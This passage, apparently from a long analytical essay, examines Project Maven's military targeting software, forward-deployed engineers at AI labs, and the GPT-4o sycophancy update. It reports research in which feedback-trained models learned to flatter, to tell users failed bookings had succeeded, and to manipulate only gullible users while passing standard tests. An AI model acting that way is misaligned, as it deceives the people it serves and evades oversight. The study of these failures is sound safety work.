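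This protection works only for errors that a soldier can see. A label on the wrong vehicle is obvious to anyone watching the same video, but a vehicle the algorithm never marked is easy to overlook, especially for people who rely on the marks. Testing by a separate firm is valuable for this reason. But MORSE worked inside the same programme as the companies it tested, and the study doesn't establish whether a bad test result could delay a release.

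Meanwhile, people were playing a smaller part in targeting decisions. Manson spent time with the developers of MSS in 2023 and 2024 and found that their diagram of a targeting decision showed a human involved at six points. Manson told Hendrix that computers were replacing the human at three of these, and that at another the human was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. None of this necessarily broke any rule. Military leaders often promise to keep a human "in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean involving a human at six points or at two. The practice therefore changed without a change in the written policy. This was probably not drift in the full sense, because senior officers wanted the change. General Chris Donahue, who succeeded Kurilla at the corps, told Manson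 that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

The purpose changed too, at least according to the official account. Project Maven began as an aid to intelligence analysis, and its first partner in the Army was an intelligence brigade. Cukor then found O'Callaghan and Kurilla, who wanted it for artillery, and money that intelligence officials had planned to spend differently went to that work. Probasco records the resulting friction. This fits Edwards's idea of mutual orientation fairly well, since Cukor was an ambitious project manager looking for the sponsor most interested in his work.

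Manson's reporting complicates that reading. In the early years officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson concluded that targeting was the intention all along. Work told her that he had always seen AI as a route to autonomy, including autonomy "at rest", his term for a system that finds targets and pairs them with weapons. If she is right, the leaders' purpose hardly changed, and they disclosed it in stages. The distinction matters little for companies that had agreed to help label video, because either way their work was used for something they had not been told about.

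Working beside the corps also changed the engineers. Those whom Probasco's team interviewed felt a stronger tie to the corps's mission and people, and were proud and excited to deploy with them. This is a good reason to expect careful work, but it also makes it awkward for an engineer to tell a colonel that a feature is a bad idea, particularly just after deploying with the colonel's soldiers. Probasco reports engineers who fixed things faster because of the contact, but none who turned down a request.

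It is also hard to reconstruct who asked for what. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team had monitored and managed its contracts successfully. The one criticism was that the team should document its processes more thoroughly, partly so that other offices could copy its method. This gap in documentation is serious for anyone trying to find out later why a check disappeared between one 90-day version and the next.

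### Google's withdrawal

Google's withdrawal from Maven is the clearest test of whether a developer can limit a project by leaving it. Cukor regarded Google as the best AI company in the world and hoped it would supply the algorithms and a "Google Earth for war". When employees learned of the work in 2018, they protested, and Google decided not to renew its contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

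According to Kraus, the algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them, until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its work for Maven.

Google's limit was in its own policy, so it governed only what Google's staff would do, and only until the company dropped the promise less than seven years later. It never governed the algorithms, because the Pentagon had them and could pay someone else to maintain them. To control the algorithms too, Google would have had to either get a contract requiring the Pentagon to delete the software or run the software on servers that Google could switch off. Military users on classified networks are unlikely to accept that kind of outside control, and deletion would be hard to verify because outsiders can't see how the military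 uses a tool on those networks.

The 90-day cycle makes such a withdrawal even less effective. Probasco praises ECS Federal for bringing companies in and out quickly, which is a sensible way to avoid depending on a poor supplier but works equally well against a supplier with objections. Microsoft and Amazon readily took on Maven work after Google left, and Palantir's role in the project revived its failing business with the Pentagon.

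Still, Google's departure delayed the project, and one member of the Maven team has argued that people died as a result. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike in which Maven had no part killed ten civilians. The team member wrote that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and blamed Google's resistance. Nobody can test this claim, and its author had an interest in the answer, but refusing to build something can also leave people worse off. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract was unimpressed and told Manson that people always promise to save lives without specifying how. Kraus thinks AI plainly can save lives by spotting civilians whom humans would miss, but considers its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. Kraus's view seems right, given how little evidence either side has published.

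### Experiments in war and the meaning of accuracy

Scholars in STS object to more than the error rate. Marijn Hoijtink (2022) wrote about "prototype warfare", the practice of sending unfinished technology into the field and improving it there, as commercial software companies do. Hoijtink worries that armed forces that work this way turn war itself into a place to experiment. Somalia is a much better example of this than Scarlet Dragon, whose live rounds hit practice targets, because the Maven team took software that did not work to a real conflict. Ukraine later became a second proving ground. By Manson's account, MSS still wasn't good enough there, but it was useful enough to win over doubters in the Pentagon.

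Officers reply that a system kept out of the field until it is finished will never be finished. No exercise would have shown how Maven performed on Ukrainian terrain under Russian jamming. This argument is persuasive, and FalconView's history supports it. Donahue also argued that the United States can't decline to automate if its enemies do. That is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't help the people living where the experiment takes place, who have no more say in it than Akrich's villagers had over their lamps.

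Lucy Suchman, one of the three scholars who studied the Pentagon's research calls, examined Project Maven in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020). Suchman distinguishes whether a weapon hits what its operator aimed at from whether the operator correctly identified a legitimate target, which advocates of precision weapons tend to confuse. Better sensors and faster software greatly improve a weapon's ability to hit what it is aimed at, but identifying a legitimate target depends on judgments about who people are and what they are doing, which a model that has learned to label "vehicle" or "person" can't settle.

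One defender of Maven, a key member of its team who saw US forces mistakenly fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot because it would have recognised patterns that the humans missed. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software frees up that time, analysts can identify people more carefully. Whether they do depends on what commanders ask of them, and a commander who measures targeting efficiency may prefer that they use the time on more targets.

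All of this is harder for outsiders to judge because much of what the public can see of MSS is videos and staged presentations by Palantir or the Pentagon. In one Pentagon demonstration, a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time, and orders the strike. Palantir's 2023 video of an AI assistant helping a military analyst showed an invented scenario and capabilities that the company was still planning. Such videos are useful for learning how the software is meant to work, but the company chooses the scenario, which never shows the AI mistaking something else for a target.

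### A permanent programme, and the war in Iran

MSS has since spread beyond the corps that shaped it. A five-year contract in May 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five of the military's regional and specialist commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. By that May, MSS had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimated that it had about 80,000 users roughly a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget.

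The expansion continued into the autumn. The Pentagon's AI chief said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps gave all its commands, including the reserves, access to MSS (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). On 27 November Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million to use the software for five years (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*).

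The original form of co-design can't keep up with growth like this. O'Callaghan's soldiers had an engineer beside them, while a Marine who joins now gets training materials on a secure website. To some extent, users can become developers themselves. Palantir's documentation describes Maven Logic, a tool for building, testing and releasing functions that use large language models without writing code, and another tool for setting up AI assistants. The Marines have already replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. Users now have official permission to do what Hastert wanted to do when he hid a program in a Word document. But if the same person can build, test and release a function, the outside tester who was part of the 90-day cycle may never see it.

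The largest test of MSS so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. With the system's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before MSS existed. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, also played a part. By early April the total had passed 12,000. Manson cautions that the numbers may not be due to AI, although US Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. She also quotes the former defense secretary Jim Mattis, who said that targetry is no substitute for strategy. The United States had not achieved its aims despite striking so many targets.

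On the first day, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Reports put the number of dead at more than 150 or more than 170, most of them pupils. The building was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to legal analysts at Just Security, it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and it had a painted sports field and a website. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from that data without checking current images. The weapon hit the building the officers had chosen, so the error was in choosing the target, which is the failure Suchman's distinction describes.

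People immediately suspected AI, and investigators examined whether an AI model or data program was to blame, The New York Times (2026) reported. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. They said the base would have been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have found the school.

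By July, three sources had told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the constraint in the software worked as designed and produced a warning, but a busy officer could dismiss it. A platform that refused to pass on a target until someone had looked at a recent photograph would have been much harder to ignore. It would also have been slower, which is a defect if targeting is judged by efficiency.

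The Pentagon had deliberately removed other limits before the war began. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a strategy in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, then ended it in 2025. Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. These were the customer's choices about safeguards outside the software, so no amount of testing by MORSE could have made up for them.

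Holding anyone to account for the strike has been difficult. Every item of data in MSS is tagged, so an investigator can in principle trace how a target reached the list, and Manson has heard people use this as an argument for such systems. But Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military leaders had put off ordering the standard intelligence review, which would help explain the strike, for months. In late July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) was still asking in a letter when the Pentagon would release its report and what formal procedure analysts have for raising concerns about a target.

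Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares old and new satellite images could catch another school behind a new fence, but someone would still have to act on the alert. The officers who reportedly ignored the last warnings were short of time.

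## Forward-deployed engineers: from Palantir to the AI labs' enterprise customers

A forward-deployed engineer is employed by the developer but works inside the customer's organisation, building or adapting the system there. Palantir, whose engineers sat beside the soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, invented the job, and much of the software industry has since copied it. The companies that make large language models now have hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, working with retailers, airlines and software firms.

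### The job at Palantir

Palantir traces its method to PayPal's fraud unit. In the company's account, as retold in Udekwu's *Programming Insight* (2017), PayPal's competitors tried to catch fraudulent payments automatically, while PayPal built tools that made its human investigators more effective. Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder, funded a prototype in 2004 to apply the same approach elsewhere. Palantir's engineers installed the platform on each customer's own hardware and helped fit the customer's existing data into it.

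Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, dates the job title "forward-deployed engineer" to 2011 and considers it a clever rebranding. Engineers who integrated software for customers had low status, so Palantir gave them a military-sounding name and called them "Deltas", after the Army's Delta Force. A practitioners' essay, *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, puts the title closer to Palantir's founding. A Palantir executive quoted in Fortune (2026) recalled sending engineers to remote places "in the service of incredibly skilled but non-technical operators".

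Customers pay for forward-deployed engineers because they often can't use the software they have bought. *Forward Deployed Engineering 101* (Bai, 2026) gives the example of an oil company that buys Foundry, Palantir's platform for organising data and building applications on it. The company knows about pipelines but has few programmers, so Palantir's engineers also build the application, and the customer in effect buys a result. Bai, who worked at Palantir and is now at Anthropic, recalled that Palantir's average contract was $4 million, compared with $1.2 million at the next company on his list. He gave no date or method for either figure.

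Palantir's advertisement for the job describes the work as "a radical commitment to the outcome". The company wants people who don't accept a product's existing limits: "You push past them, rewrite them, or discard them entirely." This means technical limits, and applicants must also have experience with access controls, permissions and privacy. But they need only six months of work experience, and a new arrival can't always tell which limits are there for a reason. For example, the odd plugs on the solar lamps Akrich studied looked like a flaw but served a purpose.

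### The labs set up deployment companies

Job postings for forward-deployed engineers on Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later, according to Business Insider figures in Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). Some of that growth probably comes from employers giving existing jobs a fashionable title. But the two best-known AI labs have also invested a lot of money in forward deployment.

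Anthropic moved first, announcing a services company on 4 May 2026 with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the intended customers as mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the engineers to do this work themselves. The venture bought the start-up Fractional AI, whose staff form its core together with Anthropic engineers, according to Hellman & Friedman. It took the name Ode in July. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) puts its funding at $1.5 billion and reports that Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it can't. Ode had about 160 people by August, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). In October Anthropic was reportedly planning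 a similar firm for Europe with the investor Hg (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*).

On 11 May, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2026) launched the majority-owned OpenAI Deployment Company with 19 partners and more than $4 billion. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 forward-deployed engineers and deployment specialists. A second acquisition in July would bring the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

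The investors bring customers as well as money. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and the backers of Anthropic's venture offer a network of hundreds, according to GIC's (2026) press release. A private equity firm may therefore own part of both the supplier and the customer. An engineer who thinks an approval step is worth keeping could have to argue with someone who has a stake in both companies and wants the savings from removing it.

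### From the first meeting to the product team

A typical engagement at the Deployment Company begins with a diagnostic, in which the engineers look for where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and operating teams then help choose a few workflows. The engineers build a prototype and connect the model to the customer's data, tools and controls.

Anthropic illustrates this first stage with a network of physician practices where clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, billing codes, requests for insurers' approval and compliance reviews. Engineers meet with the clinicians and IT staff to learn "where time disappears in a shift". The example includes compliance reviews among the chores that keep clinicians from their patients. They often are, but some are also safety constraints that protect patients, who don't take part in these meetings.

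A prototype that impresses people in a demonstration may still fail in everyday work, so the team needs a test. The customer's own past cases, such as the hypothetical insurer's old claims, are the obvious material. The engineers score a version on these cases, study its errors, change the prompt or the tools, and score it again. OpenAI asks for experience with this loop, including "tightening success criteria over time", in an advertisement for engineers who build shared tools for this work. Once the system is in production, its failures provide new test cases.

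In the last stage, the engineer reports findings back to the developer. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer*, for a post in London, defines success as use in production, measurable effects on the customer's work and "eval-driven feedback that changes product and model roadmaps". An eval is a test of the kind just described, so a customer's test cases can influence what OpenAI's researchers work on next. This process is slower than training a model directly on users' reactions, but it can affect just as many people.

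These advertisements also show where the companies place safety in the job. Anthropic, which lists its *Forward Deployed Engineer* job under Sales, requires engineers to make sure that products meet customers' requirements "while maintaining our high standards for safety and reliability". OpenAI's engineers are to work closely with its security team and its governance, risk and compliance team. Both companies thus treat safety as a condition on the work, but for a related job leading deployments, OpenAI defines success as "delivered outcomes and adoption in critical workflows". An engineer who keeps a useful check that slows adoption has done what Anthropic asks for but may look worse on OpenAI's measures. In practice, managers may judge their staff differently from what the advertisements suggest.

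Payment may soon push in the same direction. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the venture is trying to charge for results. Most of its clients pay a fixed fee and fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site. OpenAI has let some major customers choose to pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. This protects customers from paying for software that doesn't work, but it also means that a great deal of money depends on how a completed task is defined.

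### How a test suite becomes the specification

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle refund requests, and its written specification requires the assistant to follow the shop's refund rules. The embedded engineer builds an evaluation suite from 1,000 past requests and tests two versions. Version A resolves 700 requests without human help, but 14 of these are refunds that the rules forbid. Version B resolves 800, including 64 forbidden refunds. The suite scores only the number of requests resolved, so the team chooses B.

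Nobody decided to relax the refund rules, and they are still in the written specification. But in practice the suite now serves as the specification, and it doesn't penalize improper refunds.

The engineer can repair this by subtracting a penalty, *c*, for each improper refund. Version A then scores 700 − 14*c* and version B scores 800 − 64*c*. A wins when

700 − 14*c* > 800 − 64*c*

which simplifies to 50*c* > 100, or *c* > 2. Moving from A to B gains 100 resolutions at the cost of 50 more improper refunds, so B is worth choosing only if an improper refund does less harm than two resolutions do good.

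| Penalty *c* | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 800 | B |
| 1 | 686 | 736 | B |
| 2 | 672 | 672 | tie |
| 5 | 630 | 480 | A |

A penalty of 1 only stops improper refunds from counting as successes. That sounds like a sensible correction, and B still wins.

Whoever writes the scoring script may well set *c* without noticing, because leaving it out sets it to zero. The shop's finance department could choose a better value. If an unresolved request costs $6 in staff time and an average improper refund costs $40, then *c* is about 6.7 and the shop should choose A. A shop with the same staff costs that sells phone cases for $9 would get a *c* of 1.5 and should choose B. Both choices are reasonable, so a supplier that builds one value of *c* into its product for everybody will serve one of the shops badly.

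The developer also has a financial interest in the answer. If it earns a fee for each resolved request, B brings in about 14% more than A. If the contract pays no fee for improper refunds, B still brings in about 7% more. Recommending A would therefore reduce the developer's income, unless the contract made it pay for mistakes.

The shop's accounts also omit costs that fall on other people. Suppose the shop is a marketplace that charges every refund to the small trader who sold the goods. An improper refund then costs the marketplace almost nothing, and its finance department could truthfully report that *c* is close to zero. The traders would disagree, but they had no part in writing the suite.

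Raising *c* can even make things worse for shoppers. A version that turns down every doubtful request will pay few improper refunds, but it will also refuse people who are owed their money. If a polite refusal counts as a resolution in the suite, the shopper with a broken kettle is recorded as a success. Preventing this takes a separate penalty for wrongful refusals, but the shop has less reason to set that penalty high because it keeps the money when a refund is wrongly refused. Pressure to raise it would have to come from consumer law or the developer.

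A developer could also replace the penalty with a limit. Under a penalty with any fixed *c*, enough extra resolutions will make up for any number of improper refunds. If the developer instead rejects every version that pays more than 20 improper refunds per 1,000 requests, B fails no matter how many requests it resolves. A safety constraint should work this way, though someone still has to choose the limit.

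No scoring rule helps with harms too rare to appear in the test suite. If the assistant reveals one shopper's address to another once in 10,000 requests, a suite of 1,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. It is safer to restrict the assistant's permissions so that it can't open any account but the shopper's own. An engineer on site is well placed to suggest this restriction because they have seen which databases the assistant can reach.

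### Which requests reach everyone else

Engineers in the field discover features that other customers would pay for, and the developer wants those features in its product. Pollock and Williams, in *Software and organisations* (2008), use the term "generification" for turning particular requests into a general product. They studied the large programs that organisations use to manage their finances, staff and records. Suppliers of these programs sort requests from many customers, build some into the standard product and leave out the rest.

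*From Artefacts to Infrastructures*, by Monteiro, Pollock and colleagues, describes how one supplier did this when it moved into higher education. It invited pilot universities from around the world to week-long meetings at its European headquarters. When its staff asked whether universities needed to keep records of failed courses, one university's representatives saw no need, while another's wanted to keep a history. The Belgian representatives said that "in our case, things are completely different!" Over time the supplier persuaded the universities to look for similarities instead. When it still couldn't merge their rules on students' progress, it settled for two templates, one American and one European.

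The supplier rejected other requests as specific to one university. The Belgian university complained to the other pilot sites that these rejections were becoming a strategy, and said the supplier should look for the general concept behind each local situation. Customers in large, growing or strategically useful markets could influence the product, while the lowest-ranked customers got extra functions only if they paid for them.

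This sorting can protect a common standard. If a safety constraint is part of the shared product, a customer can't remove it just by persuading the engineer on site. The customer has to convince the developer that other customers want the change too, and some of them may object. The sorting can also spread safeguards. If one clinic's engineer finds that the assistant leaves allergies out of its summaries, the developer can add a test for that and protect every clinic.

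But the same process can spread one customer's priorities. Bai's rule is that behaviour unique to one customer stays in that customer's system, while anything useful to more than one belongs in the shared platform. This is sound advice about maintenance, because it avoids having to look after 55 separate code bases. It is a poor safety rule, though, because almost any customer might want to skip an approval step, so that change would qualify for the shared platform.

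OpenAI plans to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" from its deployments, and Anthropic asks its engineers to codify repeatable ones. If "effective" means widely adopted, the patterns that spread will be the ones customers resisted least. They may also reach new customers without the safeguards the original customers had in place. A large bank can loosen a setting because its compliance department will catch mistakes, but a community bank that receives the same setting as a default may have two people doing that job.

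Monteiro and colleagues also describe a case in which close contact at the start did little to protect customers low in the hierarchy once their supplier had more important ones. In 1996 Norway's five largest hospitals began a project with Siemens to build a common electronic patient record, and the plan was to involve users. Siemens gave priority to projects in larger markets, and in 1999 it bought an American health software company and made the project global. Only a few representatives from each hospital still took part. In late 2003, four years after the system was due, it covered between 30% and 40% of a patient record. Staff at one hospital printed each electronic note for the paper file, and new laws also required more records, so over 300 shelf metres of paper ended up on the floor.

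A change that helps one group in a workplace can hurt another. At a hospital in northern Norway, standard nursing plans helped the nurses but weakened their cooperation with physicians and psychologists, who had relied on the nurses' earlier free-text reports.

Udekwu's study suggests that when a supplier reuses features built for one customer, it can also pass on that customer's view of the world. Palantir applied an approach developed for payment fraud to counter-terrorism, finance and public health. Udekwu argues that these problems share a form, anomaly detection, in which a system looks for departures from what counts as normal. The categories come from what organisations fear, and Udekwu's list includes whistleblowers alongside cybercriminals and terrorists. An employer may well see a whistleblower as a threat, but the public often has good reason to disagree. Udekwu worked from public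 material such as demonstration videos, patents and conference talks, so the study is good evidence of how Palantir presents problems, but it can't be used to trace a particular request from one customer to the next.

Most of Ode's customers own the software it builds for them and may resell it, according to Le Fil IA. One is LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance. It paid Ode a few million dollars to build an agent that cuts the time to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate is now selling the agent to other companies, which had no say in the tests it had to pass.

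### Safeguards added and friction removed

LogicGate's agent is a documented case of removing friction, but the published figure doesn't show what happened during the 30 days it eliminated. If new clients were just waiting for someone to copy their data, the agent only helped. If some of that time was spent checking the data, the agent may also have removed a safeguard.

The documented safeguards come from related settings. According to Palantir, PayPal's fraud tools caught criminals while leaving the decision to people, but PayPal built them for its own staff. Maven's developers improved an algorithm after soldiers noticed it getting worse. Without an engineer's help, the Norwegian nurses entered some information twice as a safeguard, because colleagues read the daily report aloud at the change of shift but not the nursing plan.

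In their own material, the companies mention safeguards mainly as skills they want. Palantir's requirements cover access and privacy, and OpenAI wants deployment leads to deal with a customer's constraints at the start. Bai recommends putting several engineers on each project so that the customer doesn't depend on one person's memory, which would have answered the main criticism of FalconView. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon treats embedded engineers themselves as a safeguard.

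Most of these measures protect the customer. A bank suffers if it leaks its own data or loses its only expert, so it will readily pay an engineer to prevent either. The traders and shoppers in the refund example are not the customer, so they depend on somebody's goodwill or on the law for protection.

There is little independent evidence on any of this. Company announcements describe intentions, and Anthropic's example of physician practices is an illustration rather than a report on a client. The best studies of generification cover suppliers of older business software, whose engineers could at least read the rules they were changing. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said that many of its contracts contain "massive NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) clauses. Such clauses hide the safeguards engineers add as well as those they remove, so the companies may have better records than they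 are free to disclose.

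## GPT-4o and Cursor: models trained on their users' reactions

An engineer who sits with a customer hears requests in words and can argue with them. Some developers use the faster method of training the model directly on users' reactions through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and so did Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor. Users changed these models by pressing a thumbs-up button or keeping a line of code, without having asked for any change.

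### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively, which is dangerous in a product that many people consult about their personal lives. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

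OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, involving fresher data, memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the ratings from the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain.

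OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The optimization target moved away from the spec, which had not changed.

The update passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which staff run before release, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company's researchers, however, were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

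The A/B test had a worse flaw. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people rate flattery too highly, training on their ratings teaches the model to flatter too much, and the added flattery will look like an improvement in an A/B test that uses the same ratings.

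Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the version was known internally as HH and that users who tried it were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the investigation as finding that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says that it relied on the positive signals from users and that this was "the wrong call". The model drifted towards flattery without anyone deciding that it should, but people with the authority to stop the release had heard the doubts and went ahead.

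After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and poor reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates, because its release notes had included too little information about this one.

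Later models scored better on sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). These second-hand figures are encouraging, but they come from the kind of offline test that missed the problem in April.

### How a weight reverses a ranking

The reward in this kind of training is often a weighted sum:

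*R* = *w*₁ × quality + *w*₂ × approval

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a plan to put their savings into a café, and the budget leaves out the rent. A candid answer mentions the rent and scores 0.9 for quality but only 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer praises the plan and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. With *w*₁ fixed at 1, the flattering answer wins when

0.6 + 0.9*w*₂ > 0.9 + 0.4*w*₂

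which simplifies to *w*₂ > 0.6.

Training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard method that maximizes reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the method multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(β*R*), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The number β measures how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. If the café chatbot starts out flattering 20% of the time and β is 10, the results are as follows.

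| Approval weight *w*₂ | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 65% |

When the approval term has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher and training still reduces flattery, but by less than it would without that term. A developer who compared the model only with its starting point would see an improvement.

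Under this formula, changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose that thumbs ratings get a weight of 0.4, and that a second signal, such as whether the user returns the next day, gets the same weight and gives each answer the same score as the thumbs ratings do. With either signal alone, the candid answer stays ahead. With both, the combined weight is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the flattering answer wins. Halving *w*₁ would also lower the threshold to 0.3, even if the approval weight stayed the same.

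Approval and accuracy do not always conflict. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply endorses a false claim, and proved that this can stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. The method requires a reliable detector of false agreement, and they have not tested it in training.

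They also conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it. With thumbs ratings, the user who wrote the question is the one who rates the answer.

### Simulated users, then real ones

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before the GPT-4o update. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, talk to simulated users played by other language models. In each round, they trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds.

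- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, the model learned to tell them that it had succeeded, because they could not see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
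- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

In another test of the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made most users independent-minded and only a few gullible. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

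The countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the model from making false claims about bookings, but it then began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the harm, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding the safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. OpenAI's remedy of adding sycophancy tests could therefore miss a model that flatters only a few susceptible people.

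These results depend on users who were programmed to reward bad behaviour, and the researchers admit that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. The experiment shows that ratings that reward bad behaviour are enough to produce manipulation, but not how often real people give them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with real users of Meta's chatbot, who can put a heart on an answer and do so about once in 1,000 answers. The team trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts and compared them live, with at least a million prompts for each.

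| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

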